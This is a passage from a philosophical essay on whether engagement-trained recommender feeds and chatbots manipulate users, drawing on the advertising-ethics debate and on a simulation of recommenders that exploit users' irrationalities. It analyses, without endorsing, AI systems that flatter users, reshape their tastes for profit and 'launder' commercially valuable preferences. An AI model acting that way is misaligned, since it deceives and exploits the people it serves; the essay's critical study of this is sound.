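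Under Klenk's definition, the influence must aim at some goal, and the means must not have been chosen because they reveal reasons to the person. He allows "aim" to refer to what a system is for, so the definition does not require a mind. The cook's feed clearly qualifies, and Klenk says that recommenders set to hold people's attention do too. The third premise of the argument nearly repeats his definition, so anyone who accepts the definition will find it hard to deny the fourth premise. The chatbot may be a mixed case. If its company also rewards correct answers, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, some of its answers survive training because they inform people, and others because they please people.

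The problem with this definition is its breadth. Klenk concedes that it might make every generative AI system manipulative, which would erase the line between legitimate and illegitimate uses. A comedian who keeps the jokes that get laughs is also choosing means for their effect, without trying to reveal reasons. If that makes her a manipulator, then manipulation is often harmless and the fifth premise looks doubtful.

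Klenk suggests comparing what a system did with what it would have done if the aim had been to reveal reasons to that user. This test might narrow down what counts as manipulation. It is fairly easy to apply to the cook, because she came to learn and recipes would have taught her, but much harder to apply to someone who opens the app to be amused.

Cohen, in *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation* (2025), accepts that manipulation is often harmless and denies that it has necessary and sufficient conditions. He argues that influences count as manipulation to the degree that they resemble clear cases, which are connected by the metaphor of operating a person like a machine. Relevant features include intending to influence someone in that way, getting into the person's head, exploiting psychological weaknesses, lacking transparency, having unwanted effects, and departing from what people would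 expect in the situation.

The cook's feed has several of these features. It is opaque, it works on her psychology, and it has an effect she would not have wanted when she began. But it lacks the intention, and it departs only a little from what people now expect of a video app. It is therefore a fairly strong but imperfect case. The chatbot is a considerably weaker one because flattery is easier to notice. Cohen's metaphor suits gradient training unusually well, since the training treats a user as a function that turns what the system shows her into clicks. His account therefore supports most of the critics' fourth premise but undermines the fifth. His book and Noggle's came out within months of each other, and the Journal of Practical Ethics scheduled an exchange between the two authors for September 2026.

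### Manipulation without intent

Most of these definitions mention an intention, which a feed does not have in the ordinary sense. It still seems too hasty to conclude that feeds and chatbots cannot themselves manipulate anyone, even if their owners can use them to do so. If a human editor had led the cook from recipes to quarrels by the same route and for the same purpose, many people would call it manipulation, and the effect on her would be the same.

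A second response is to drop the requirement of intent. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* illustrates a problem with this through a man called Daniel, in whom another person triggers a sudden desire to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a past relationship. The desire bypasses his reasoning, yet the other person has not manipulated him. A definition without intent must exclude Daniel's case but still count the feed as manipulative. The paper is optimistic that such a definition can be found. Klenk's requirement of a goal is one way to provide it, because nothing in Daniel's encounter had the purpose of changing him.

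According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other philosophers say machines manipulate in a looser sense or exert "manipulation-like" influence. This avoids the dispute about minds but weakens the argument, since a critic would then need a separate reason to think manipulation-like influence is wrong.

Another version of the argument attributes the intention to the company and requires a weaker kind of intention. Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator needs only to aim at getting someone to do what he wants and to be reckless about how he does it. He need not be aware of having that aim. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. Joan makes them feel guilty, and her gifts seem manipulative, though she does not consciously intend to cause guilt. A company that trains for watch time meets Baron's standard more easily than Joan does,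 because it fully intends to get people to watch more. The only open question is whether it took reasonable care over the means.

Some evidence suggests that companies know the risk. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports that recommender companies have had to push angry posts and clickbait down their rankings, probably in part because the systems had learned to promote such posts to hold attention. A company with that experience can hardly claim it didn't know its training might select bad means. This seems to me the best reply to the objection, because it puts the responsibility on people who could have acted differently.

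Carroll and colleagues divide manipulation into four features that researchers can study separately, instead of offering their own definition. They also describe how one might test for each feature.

| Feature | Meaning | Possible test | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incentive | Influencing people raises the system's reward in training | Draw a causal diagram and look for a path from the system's actions through the person to the reward | A system may never act on an incentive, and may behave manipulatively by chance without one |
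| Intent | The system behaves as if it were planning how to reach its objective | Change the effects of its actions and see whether it adapts to keep its influence | Researchers do not agree on a measure, and many systems have no readable model of the world |
| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them | Ask people, or measure how well they understand the system | A question can prompt people to say yes, and even designers do not fully understand their systems |
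| Harm | The person would have been better off without the influence | Estimate how the person would have changed without the system | Choosing the comparison requires a value judgement |

"Intent" here describes behaviour and implies nothing about consciousness. If viewers like the cook grew tired of quarrels and the feed then produced the same nightly habit in another way, that would be evidence of intent in this sense. Carroll and colleagues insist that such findings would not relieve designers of responsibility.

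They also explain why leaving out any of the features causes trouble. A definition without intent would count a system that tried something harmful once, at random, as a manipulator. A definition without harm or covertness would also count a program that chooses the order of maths exercises, because its purpose is to change what students believe. They think covertness is probably essential because someone who knows about an influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. I doubt that this division is complete. A parent who buys a phone for a nagging teenager knows about the influence and doesn't welcome it, but "coerced" is too strong a word.

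Of these four features, the cook's feed has incentive and covertness. Researchers could test for intent, and the harm depends on how much she would have valued learning to cook. The chatbot has a clear incentive to please and is partly covert.

### Whether the training method matters

Marketers chose tactics by their results long before anyone used gradient methods. A shop that moves its sweets next to the till because they sell better there is doing the same. A defender can argue that if this is acceptable, so is training a feed in the same way, and that if it is manipulative, the gradient method is not what makes it so.

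The objection is correct about individual acts. Someone who worked out the cook's path by hand and used it for profit would be at least as much to blame as a company that found it by training. People have long disagreed about whether advertising of that kind is acceptable. But a method can be neutral in itself and still make manipulation more common or harder to stop. Gradient training differs from ordinary marketing in three ways that might have these effects.

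One reply is scale, but it is weak on its own because reaching more people multiplies any harm without changing the kind of act. Scale matters more for supervision. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who argues that companies which personalise advertising create so many versions that they may be unable to monitor them all or recover them later. Courts usually ask how a reasonable person would react to an advertisement, and that test does not suit one aimed at a specific person at a specific moment.

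Personal targeting is a stronger reply. A good salesperson also adapts to the customer, but the customer can see it happening. Susser and colleagues imagine a psychiatrist whose advertisements appear only to people suspected of having depression, at the times of day when they are likely to feel worst. Every word of the advertisements could be true. The objection is to the choice of whom to show them to and when, which those people cannot see.

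The most important difference is that nobody has to judge the means. A copywriter who writes a misleading headline knows what it says and can refuse to write it, and a manager who approves it can reconsider. In gradient training, no one has to look at what an adjustment does to a user. This makes deliberate cruelty less likely, but it also removes an opportunity for a decent person to object.

Companies can put some of that judgement back by penalising ways of getting attention that they consider unacceptable. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) reproduces a simplified feed formula that subtracts ten times the probability that a post is clickbait and seven times the probability that it is low-quality news. But these penalties apply to single posts, and there may be nothing wrong with any single video that the cook saw. The order in which she saw them over three months changed her. To penalise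 that kind of influence, a company would have to measure what its users want over time and decide which changes are acceptable.

A company might also say that it cannot avoid influencing people, because it has to put something at the top of the feed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges (small changes in how choices are presented) with the example of a crowded train. Passengers cannot help bumping into each other, but that does not mean a man on his way to a job interview may deliberately bump a rival candidate out of the door as it closes.

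### Why manipulation is held to be wrong

The simplest explanation of why manipulation is wrong is that it harms people, who can lose money, time or friends. But harm cannot be the full explanation, because most people think there is something wrong with manipulating a person even for her own good. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) offers a more general argument from welfare. People usually know most about their own lives, and manipulators replace their choices with those of outsiders who lack important information. A video company might answer that it has years of data on its users, but clicks alone probably do not contain what a user knows about her own life.

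Susser and colleagues think that the deeper harm is to autonomy, a person's capacity to make her own decisions for reasons she recognises as hers. Manipulation can damage it by leading her to pursue ends she has not chosen or to act for reasons that are not really her own. They imagine someone who has struggled all her life with a bad habit and wakes one day to find it gone. She would be glad, but might also be confused and suspicious, because she would no longer understand herself. On this view, even a feed that secretly made the cook a better cook would do her some harm, though the benefit could outweigh it.

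Sarah Buss disagrees, arguing that manipulation leaves people to make their own choices and usually depends on their doing so, and that an autonomous person would not reject all of it. Courtship, for example, involves a good deal of manipulation. Buss's first point is weaker when the influence changes what a person wants. The cook does choose every video, but the feed has helped shape the desires behind her choices, and she had no chance to consider whether she wanted to have those desires.

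A third explanation is that manipulation is disrespectful because it treats a person as a thing. Claudia Mills writes that manipulators care about reasons only as "causal levers", and will use a bad one if it works as well as a good one. Renzo describes a more specific insult, in which the manipulator uses the person's own ability to act on reasons to serve someone else's ends. Either description could apply to a company that trains its model on watch time alone, since that objective does not distinguish good reasons to watch from bad ones. The disrespect would come from the company, because software has no attitude towards anyone.

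Sophie Gibert thinks all such explanations are mistaken. She argues that manipulation is not wrong in itself, and that when it is wrong, it is because it infringes some other right. If Gibert is correct, a critic of the cook's feed has to say which of the cook's rights the company infringed. Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, replies that the more serious question is whether manipulation is wrong by default, and notes that Gibert takes her counterexamples from legal advocacy, negotiation and games. Players and negotiators know that the other side will try to outmanoeuvre them, but someone who opens an app to learn to cook has not obviously agreed to anything similar.

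Few philosophers think that manipulation is always wrong all things considered. An interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is has probably done the right thing. Baron holds that manipulation is presumptively wrong, but that the presumption fails in some settings, such as drama and sport, and that other considerations can outweigh the wrong even where the presumption holds. The encyclopedia treats this view as plausible, and it is roughly what "unless something outweighs the wrong" means in the fifth premise. For a commercial feed, the obvious considerations that might outweigh the wrong are people's enjoyment and the free service that the revenue pays for.

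Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* (2026), rejects even the presumption that manipulation is wrong. He argues that no single feature that makes acts wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case of manipulation. He also calls manipulation a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate and understand each other when rational persuasion would fail or make things worse. In this broad sense, a host manipulates a shy guest by tactfully distracting him from his nerves, and this improves the party.

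Critics of profit-driven training can accept Cohen's point and limit their premise to manipulation that serves the manipulator and that the target would object to if they found out. This avoids Cohen's examples, because the host acts for the guest's sake and the guest would probably welcome it if he found out. The premise could still cover the company, which acts for revenue, since the cook might well object. But it covers fewer systems than before, because critics must now show that users would object, and some would not.

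### Behaviour and second-order desires

Brown makes a related argument that does not depend on any definition of manipulation. It uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, and second-order desires, or meta-preferences, such as a smoker's wish to be free of the craving. Brown argues that living authentically requires knowing which desires one endorses on reflection and acting on them.

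Recommenders mostly learn from behaviour, which is poor evidence of what people endorse. Brown imagines scrolling past one video and stopping at another for twelve seconds. He may have stopped because he enjoyed it and wants more, because it caught his eye although he thinks such videos are a waste of time, because he hated it, or because his wife had started talking to him and he wasn't watching at all. The system receives the same data in each case and is likely to recommend more videos like it. Brown concludes that recommenders set people's behaviour against their second-order desires "by design", even if nobody wants that result.

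Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song as evidence that the conflict is real. Participants could set limits on their phone use that were hard to override. Without being paid to, 78% set binding limits and were still using them in the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. This shows that many people want to use their phones less than they do. Brown's argument does not require evidence that recommenders created the extra desire, which the experiment does not provide, because a feed can fail people just by serving the impulses they already have.

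The argument applies to systems that learn the wrong thing about people, including many that have no incentive to change anyone, so it supports a different complaint from manipulation. It also depends on how much a company relies on behaviour to infer preferences. Some companies also collect stated preferences, but a thumbs-up records a momentary reaction, not how people would like their tastes to develop.

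Brown does not think recommenders are entirely bad for authenticity. He describes a BBC journalist, Ellie House, who realised she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept suggesting stories and music with lesbian and bisexual themes. The suggestions led her to ask the question, though they did not settle it. He also invents a case in which suggestions mislead someone. A progressive Muslim woman sees a stream of conservative religious posts, decides she must be behaving like a conservative, and distances herself from her family, when the system was actually responding to her neighbourhood. Brown therefore wants recommenders to explain their suggestions and let users say what they want to see, though he admits that many users ignore the controls they already have.

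The cook is a harder case for this view. At first she wants to learn, and the quarrels get in the way. If the feed also changes what she endorses, so that she comes to see cooking as a chore and the quarrels as her real interest, her first- and second-order desires will agree again. Brown's test of alignment would then detect no problem, although the company would have changed her more deeply than before. Asking her what she wants would reveal the change only if someone had also asked her at the start.

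## The argument that it is ordinary and often useful commerce

A defender of the video company could say that the cook opened an app, found something she liked more than recipes, and went on watching it for free. People pick up tastes from shops, friends and television, and hardly anyone objects. On this view, a company that trains a feed for profit does what sellers have always done, with better tools. Economists and philosophers debated the same question about advertising for decades, and much of what they said also applies to trained systems.

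### Wants that sellers create

The best-known attack on advertising is *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society* by the economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1958). Economists had defended ever-higher production by saying that it satisfies people's wants. Galbraith thought this defence fails if production also creates the wants. He imagined a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. If the man had done nothing to bring on the demons, we should applaud anyone who found him the shirts. But if he had bred the demons himself, and each new shirt stirred them up further, he might be better off with fewer demons. Galbraith added that hungry people don't need advertisers to tell them to eat, so a want that advertisers can create is probably not very urgent.

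His argument is more about evidence than manipulation. A seller who created a want can't cite satisfying it as proof of a benefit. The same objection applies to video companies that use hours watched to measure how well they serve people, because some of those hours may come from a want that the feed created.

Another economist, Friedrich Hayek, replied in 1961 with *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, reprinted in the collection *Hayek for the 21st Century* (2025). He agreed that people get nearly all their wants from others, and that probably only the wants for food, shelter and sex are innate. But he denied that learned wants are therefore unimportant. Nobody wanted novels before someone wrote them, and schools deliberately teach children to like literature. He argued that if wants created by producers had little value, most of culture would have little value too.

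This part of Hayek's reply applies fully to trained systems. If a music service's recommendations lead someone to love the cello, her life is probably better for it, even though the company earns money whenever she listens. Critics of a feed therefore have to say what is wrong with the wants it creates or with the way it creates them, not merely that it creates them.

Hayek also accused Galbraith of blurring the difference between influencing wants and determining them. Every producer tries to shape what people want, but each is only one influence among many, and customers can still choose between all the competing offers. Even people under pressure from a single producer would soon notice what everyone else was buying, and Hayek thought this would affect them far more than the producer's efforts. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could determine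 what people want.

Here the analogy is weaker, because Hayek relied on facts about the markets of his day. Neighbours saw the same shop windows and advertisements. A feed shows each person a different selection, and on a social network it also picks which of her friends' posts she sees. Other people's example, which is supposed to offset the feed's influence, therefore reaches her partly through the feed. The feed also records how she reacts to each item and adjusts the next one, whereas a manufacturer who rented a billboard learned little more than whether sales went up.

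She still has colleagues, family and other apps, so the company does not determine what she wants. But critics can object without claiming that it does. In the one-user example above, pushes too small to show in the user's ratings added up to a large change in taste over 100 rounds.

Defenders of recommenders can also argue that platforms have less reason than Hayek's producers to change what people want. A shoe company sells only shoes, so it has to make people want them, whereas a video platform has millions of videos and can usually find one that a person already likes. The platform gains from changing that person's tastes only if some tastes are more profitable or easier to predict than others.

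### Whether advertising undermines autonomy

In *Advertising and Behavior Control*, the philosopher Robert Arrington (1982) defended advertisers against the charge that they undermine autonomy. He imagined seeing a television commercial for a hair dye and suddenly wanting to look young again. He used Frankfurt's idea of second-order desires to decide whether such a desire is really one's own. A kleptomaniac may disown his urge to steal, but Arrington thought people fully accept most of the desires they get from advertisements. His main evidence was that they often buy the same product again without regret.

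He thought most of these purchases are rational and free as well. Nobody can know every fact about a product, so a rational buyer needs only the facts that bear on what she already wants. If she buys a lipstick for a feeling of adventure, she may get the feeling, and if she doesn't, she probably won't buy it again. A purchase is compulsive only if the buyer goes ahead despite knowing a good reason not to, as when a man buys a sports car that leaves his family short of food.

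Arrington also set out three conditions for controlling someone. The controller must intend the other person to act in a certain way, that intention must bring about the action, and the controller must intend to supply any missing condition necessary for it. He argued that advertisers usually do not meet the third condition because they rely on desires their customers already have, such as the desire for youth or power.

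Two of these arguments are less convincing for a trained feed. If a company trains a feed to increase return visits, those visits can't also serve as independent evidence that people endorse what they watch. The third condition for control is also easier to meet. A commercial makes one appeal, which works or fails. A feed trained on long-run watch time can try one appeal after another, and if a user lacks the interest that would keep her watching, the training rewards creating that interest. Arrington conceded in a note that advertisers control their customers to the extent that they intentionally mould basic desires. The company could still answer that it never intended to mould those desires.

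Roger Crisp, in *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire* (1987), replied that Arrington had set the standard for autonomy too low. Crisp accepted advertisements that tell people about a clothes sale, since they still decide which jacket they like and whether they can afford it. He objected to advertisements that link a product to unconscious desires for power or sex, or that repeat a name until people remember it. He argued that many people have a second-order desire not to be manipulated without their knowledge and for no good reason. They accept an actor's manipulation as part of the entertainment, but he thought they would reject a desire for hair dye if they knew how an advertiser had produced it. He thought repeat purchases might show only that the advertising worked.

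Crisp proposed instead that one person controls another by causing her to act for reasons she could not accept as good ones. A student can learn how her education gave her a belief and go on holding it, but someone who discovers that a belief came from brainwashing cannot.

Crisp's case has weaknesses. One of his main examples is a New Jersey cinema that reportedly sold far more ice cream after flashing advertisements too briefly for anyone to notice, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the power of such techniques as almost certainly exaggerated. He also suggests that people who say they don't mind being manipulated may say so because they have been profoundly manipulated, which would let him discount anything a contented customer said.

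His test is still useful for feeds. Someone could show the cook a record of her first three months, explain what the company gained as she moved from recipes to quarrels, and ask whether she still wanted the quarrels. If she did, the defence would have good evidence that the taste was now her own. But outsiders can't easily run this test, because a feed has no fixed message that anyone could watch and judge, as they could a hair-dye commercial. It influences each person through the sequence of videos they saw, and the company keeps the record of that sequence.

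Arrington and Crisp also disagreed about an argument by the economist Phillip Nelson, who held that heavy advertising is useful information. He reasoned that it doesn't pay to keep advertising a product that people won't buy twice, so even someone who buys a heavily advertised product for a silly reason, such as a celebrity's endorsement, tends to get a good one. Crisp answered that persuasive advertising can keep people buying a poor product. Nelson's argument is weaker still for a feed, because recommending a video costs the platform almost nothing. A user can infer from the recommendation that similar people watched the video, which may help her, but not that anyone has risked money on its quality.

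Michael Phillips concluded in *Ethics and Manipulation in Advertising* (1997) that critics of advertising vastly overrate its power. He had reviewed a large body of research on whether advertising makes people consume more and dictates which products they choose. He agreed with the critics that advertising would probably be wrong by utilitarian, Kantian, autonomy-based and virtue-based standards if it worked as they described.

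Phillips gives critics of trained systems a reason for caution, because people have overestimated new persuasion techniques before. But research on twentieth-century mass campaigns can't establish that a feed that adapts to each user is equally weak. The feed's effects have to be measured directly. Even if they are weak on average, they could be strong for a few people, and a failed attempt to manipulate someone may still be wrong.

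### Influence that nobody can avoid

A surgeon describing an operation has to mention either the 90% survival rate or the 10% death rate first, and patients are more likely to agree when the odds are framed as survival. A platform also has to put something at the top of the feed. Defenders conclude that influence can't be wrong in itself.

Nys and Engelen (2022), in *Commercial Online Choice Architecture*, strengthen this defence, although they are critics of commercial design. They point out that people who complain about non-rational influence often assume that the user would otherwise have thought carefully. Usually she would have chosen in much the same way, under unplanned influences. Some non-rational influence is not considered manipulation at all, such as when people yawn because they see others yawn. If non-rational influence is enough to spoil a decision, most ordinary decisions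 are spoiled, including many that everyone respects.

The usual reply is that unavoidable influence does not justify influencing people deliberately, as in the earlier case of the man who bumps his rival off a crowded train. Deliberate influence is not always wrong either, since a surgeon may choose the wording that helps a frightened patient think clearly. People who influence others therefore need to defend which influence they choose and why. A platform could rank posts by date, by what users say they want, or by expected watch time over three months. All three rankings influence users, but only the last rewards the system for changing them so that they watch more.

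The sports example puts a rough limit on this defence. Most of the rise in fans' clicking came from ordinary retraining. The company could call that part an unavoidable side effect of recommending videos that people are likely to click, though even that was a choice. It can't say the same of the rest, which arises only when the training takes its own effect on the fans into account.

### Benefits and the option of leaving

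Adam Smith wrote that we get our dinner from the butcher, the brewer and the baker because they look after their own interests. Nys and Engelen use this passage to state the market defence in its strongest form. Buyers and sellers use each other to get what they want, and either can leave if their aims no longer match. A company that trains on users' behaviour can claim to serve its customers as the baker does, while paying unusually close attention to what they want.

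The benefits of personalisation can be large. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, reports that personalised models did 15 to 30% better than ordinary ones on LaMP, a benchmark that tests how well language models adapt to individual users. A doctor and a worried patient need different explanations of the same diagnosis, and a personalised chatbot can give each of them a suitable one. Personalisation can also help people do what they already intend. Nys and Engelen mention fitness apps that encourage people to go for an extra run.

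The freedom to leave protects people well against a service that bores or annoys them, but less well against slow changes in what they want, because they decide whether to leave by the tastes they have at the time. The cook stays because she now likes the quarrels. Nys and Engelen similarly warn that buyers often lack fixed preferences, so the match between their aims and the seller's may be only "skin-deep". But someone who came to love the cello through a music service would also stay. Both cases look the same in the company's figures, so users' decision to stay is weak evidence for either side.

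### Whether systems should know more about people

Another defence is that a system is more dangerous when it hasn't learned what people want, because it can then only exploit them rather than serve them. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) distinguish a person's preferences from her irrationalities, the ways in which she fails to act on those preferences. The two together produce her behaviour. A system that has learned only her preferences must offer her something she values to achieve what it was trained to do. One that has learned only her irrationalities can succeed only by exploiting them, so Gorman and Armstrong consider it the most dangerous kind.

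They tested the idea on a simulated recommender that chose one video a day from 1,000 new ones and earned a reward whenever the user watched to the end. Each video had five features related to preferences, such as genre, and five related to irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. Each user had ten matching numbers. If R is the distance between the video and her preferences, and I is the distance between its tricks and her weaknesses, then

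P(she watches to the end) = e^(−R² − I²)

Her benefit from watching was 10 − 100R², where zero is the value of whatever she would otherwise have done. Tricks therefore made her more likely to finish a video without benefiting her. Suppose one video has R² = 0.05 and I² = 0.6, and another has R² = 0.2 and I² = 0.05. She would finish the first 52% of the time and gain 5 points. She would finish the second 78% of the time and lose 10 points, but a system with this reward would pick it.

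Across 150 simulated users, a recommender that knew everything about them got about 77% of its videos finished, but left them about 2.4 points worse off on average than if they had done something else. One that always chose the video the user would most enjoy got only about 46% finished, but left people about 3 points better off. Two other recommenders, one that started out knowing only users' preferences and one that knew only their irrationalities, got fewer videos finished at first than the one that knew everything. Of all the recommenders rewarded for completed views, the one that knew preferences did the least harm at first, while the one that knew irrationalities did the most, even more than the one that knew everything. As both learned the rest from what people watched, their results moved towards those of the recommender that knew everything.

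These results support only part of the defence. Knowing preferences first made the recommender less harmful for a while, but every system rewarded for completed views left users worse off, and the only one that helped them had a different objective. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that systems should learn directly what people value rather than infer it from their behaviour. This doesn't justify collecting more clicks, because clicks reflect irrationalities as well as preferences. The simulated users' preferences never changed, so the simulation can't show whether a system that knows what someone wants is more or less likely to alter it.

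Gârbacea makes a related case for chatbots, arguing that language models should learn individual preferences because training on pooled judgements lets the majority's tastes decide how a chatbot answers everyone. Gârbacea considers the objection that a detailed profile would make people easier to manipulate, and replies in part that pooled training manipulates people too, by making them more alike. This reply is unconvincing, because on most definitions a system can make people more alike without manipulating them, and the danger of pooled training would not excuse the danger of detailed profiles.

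The rest of the reply is better. Gârbacea would let chatbots adapt freely to a user's preferred tone, length, format and level of expertise. On politically or emotionally sensitive subjects, they could adapt only with safeguards, such as telling users what they are doing and giving them control. Factual accuracy and safety would stay the same for everyone. Users could see, correct and delete what a system had learned about them, and the system would also learn meta-preferences, such as a wish to hear more than just agreeable opinions.

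Gârbacea acknowledges a risk of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually moves people towards commercially valuable wants and then appears to be serving their own wishes. Limits on what a chatbot may personalise would not fully prevent this. The chatbot could still adjust its tone freely, and if a company rewarded it for renewed subscriptions, it might learn which tone keeps a lonely person talking. The safeguards would work better if the company also changed what it rewards.

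### Why a commercial purpose may still matter

Nys and Engelen accept much of this argument but still think something is wrong. In their view, a person's autonomy has "perimeters", within which many choices are consistent with what she cares about. A shop that puts one vegetarian product at eye level may change what a vegetarian buys, but it won't get her to buy meat. A keen runner needs new shoes anyway, so a company that steers her towards its own brand leaves her autonomy intact. The fitness app even promotes autonomy. But they argue that in each case the company respects autonomy by accident or because it pays, and is otherwise indifferent to it.

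Companies can reply that they do not want to weaken anyone's self-control and simply offer what predictably works. Nys and Engelen object that people are predictable both when they pursue what they care about and when they give in to urges they would rather resist, so a company that relies on predictability will make use of both. They cite a 2017 report that Facebook could identify when teenagers felt insecure, which could have let advertisers reach them when they were worried about their looks. The company might not want to harm such users, but it could foresee that some would act on urges they did not endorse.

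One objection is that Adam Smith's baker doesn't care about his customers' autonomy either, so if this kind of indifference is wrong, most trade is wrong. Nys and Engelen's account suggests one answer: everyone knows what the baker is after, while recommendations give users the impression that the service is all about them. The baker's customers also get hungry whatever he does, whereas a company whose training rewards changing people's wants has much more effect on what its customers come to care about, and is indifferent to that effect.

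A commercial purpose also makes good conduct less dependable. The company will show the cook recipes as long as they hold her attention best, and during that time its indifference will do her no harm. Once quarrels hold her attention better, its objective gives it no reason to keep showing her recipes. A public library that trained a recommender only on loans could make the same mistake, but its librarians could change the objective without losing revenue, while the video company would have to give up income.

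## The argument that the wrong lies in concentrated power

Critics and defenders of the cook's feed disagree about what the company did to her. In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, Benn and Lazar (2022) think both sides focus too much on dealings between one company and one user. Benn and Lazar agree with defenders that most users have only a modest complaint of manipulation, but they still object strongly to the practice because it gives a few companies great power over whole populations.

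Benn and Lazar examine "automated influence", the use of AI to collect and analyse people's data and target them with material meant to shape their behaviour. The term covers online advertising, recommenders, news feeds and search results. Benn and Lazar accept that people need some of this, since nobody could navigate the internet without it.

### Wrongs to a person and wrongs in a structure

Benn and Lazar call an objection interactional if it rests on a claim that a particular person has, such as a claim not to be exploited. Such a claim can give others a duty whatever the rest of society thinks. A structural objection concerns the combined effects of many interactions, including who ends up with power, knowledge and resources. No user has a personal claim to a particular distribution of power, so people have to decide together which distribution they want. Benn and Lazar compare abolitionists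 with campaigners for a cultural group's self-determination. Abolitionists needed public support to end slavery, but slavery wronged enslaved people whether or not the public agreed. The cause of self-determination, however, has value only if people want it.

The objection that users are exploited is weak in its interactional form and stronger in its structural one. Benn and Lazar define exploitation as using an advantage in knowledge, power or resources to get terms that the other side would never accept on a more equal footing. A single user has little reason to complain of this, since her data are worth almost nothing on their own and she gets a free service in return. Benn and Lazar imagine millions of people who each own one piece of a priceless jigsaw, with many duplicates, and a collector who buys a full set cheaply and then spends heavily on assembling it. Similarly, no single user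 has lost much, but users as a group have given up something very valuable and would have demanded more if they could have bargained together.

Companies gain both money and control of what Benn and Lazar call the "means of prediction" from this exchange, and they decide what anyone may learn from it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, technology companies held location data that could have helped explain how the virus spread, and elected governments could use it only on the companies' terms.

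### Why the wrong to each user may be small

Benn and Lazar offer only a sufficient condition for manipulation. Someone manipulates a person if they undermine her decision-making power in order to change her behaviour, for example by preying on her emotions, passing whims or biases. This power is roughly her ability to make choices that advance her goals, given what she believes. Unlike Susser and colleagues, Benn and Lazar deny that manipulation has to be hidden, because many weaknesses affect even people who know about them. They think manipulation is wrong because the manipulator subordinates the person's will and treats her as an inferior.

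Like several of the accounts described earlier, this condition has trouble covering the cook's case, because it measures her decision-making power by the goals she has, and by the end her goal is to watch quarrels. The condition isn't meant to cover every case of manipulation, so the feed may still have manipulated her.

Benn and Lazar ask how much online advertising meets the condition. An advertiser can tailor its message, describing the same product to each person in whatever way is likely to sway them. This can be manipulative if it targets a weakness, though ordinary advertising also targets weaknesses. They find it more troubling that tailoring hides from each customer what others are told, since a customer who knew that her neighbour had seen a conflicting message might resist both.

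Most online advertising instead targets the product, by predicting who is likely to click on an advertisement and showing it to them. Benn and Lazar regard this as mostly familiar market segmentation, much like advertising lawnmowers in a gardening magazine. Exceptions include aiming products at people who seem depressed. Benn and Lazar think the charge of manipulation fits recommenders better than advertisements, because recommenders shape people's options, beliefs and desires to hold their attention. Even so, they doubt that being addictive makes a platform much more manipulative than a video game.

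Benn and Lazar judge manipulation more serious when it is more successful and when it leaves the person with a much worse option than she would otherwise have chosen. On the evidence they had, each attempt to influence someone online had a small chance of working. Technology companies' large share of advertising money is not evidence that targeting works, because advertisers would need the platforms that hold people's attention even if targeting did nothing. The stakes are also usually low. Often the choice is between two similar products, and advertising seems to sway people less when a decision matters more. Even a changed vote makes almost no difference to the voter, since one vote hardly ever decides an election. They make an exception for people whose whole view of the world has changed because of what algorithms served them, and say these people have been seriously wronged.

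### Does a long shot wrong its target less?

Benn and Lazar also argue that low odds make manipulation less wrong even when it works. Suppose one manipulator is certain to succeed with Ann. Another tries the same thing on Bea and 24 other people, with a 4% chance each time, and succeeds only with Bea. Benn and Lazar assume that a failed attempt is not much less wrong than a successful one made at the same odds, so the other 24 have almost as serious a complaint as Bea. If Bea's complaint were as serious as Ann's, 24 people who were never affected would each have a complaint nearly as serious as Ann's, which is hard to believe. Bea's complaint must therefore be less serious. They explain the difference by saying that an attempt that will probably fail shows less disrespect than one that is sure to work, though Bea's autonomy suffers as much as Ann's.

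The assumption about failed attempts is doubtful. A failed attempt does no damage to autonomy, so if such damage is a large part of the wrong, a failed attempt is much less wrong than a successful one. Bea could then have nearly as serious a complaint as Ann while the other 24 had hardly any. The assumption is more plausible when the manipulation concerns a brand of shampoo, but then Ann had little to complain about either. The argument is therefore weakest for people like the cook, who lose something that matters to them.

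A company with many users can also be nearly certain of a result that is unlikely for any one of them. If it tries something with a 1% chance of success on each of a million users, and the results are independent, it will almost certainly succeed with between 9,700 and 10,300 of them. It doesn't know which users those will be, but it can hardly excuse itself to them by saying that it expected to fail with each one.

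Repetition raises another difficulty, because a hundred independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, would succeed at least once 63% of the time. Benn and Lazar reply in a footnote that repeated exposures are not independent, unlike rolls of a die. This is a good answer for a single advertisement, since someone who ignores it on Monday will probably ignore it on Tuesday, but a weaker one for a feed that tries something else after each failure. A change in taste also need not be a rare, all-or-nothing event, since every push in the one-user example had a small effect.

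Clicks and purchases may also be the wrong things to count. In *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, White (2024) accepts that most targeted advertising fails and rejects the popular idea that apps take control of people's attention. White argues instead that the harm is to people's values, drawing on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's work on how simpler values replace rich ones. Benn and Lazar partly agree, saying that an attempt to influence someone can fail to change their behaviour and still alter their beliefs and desires. But this harm needs separate evidence, because an advertisement that sells nothing may also leave people's values unchanged.

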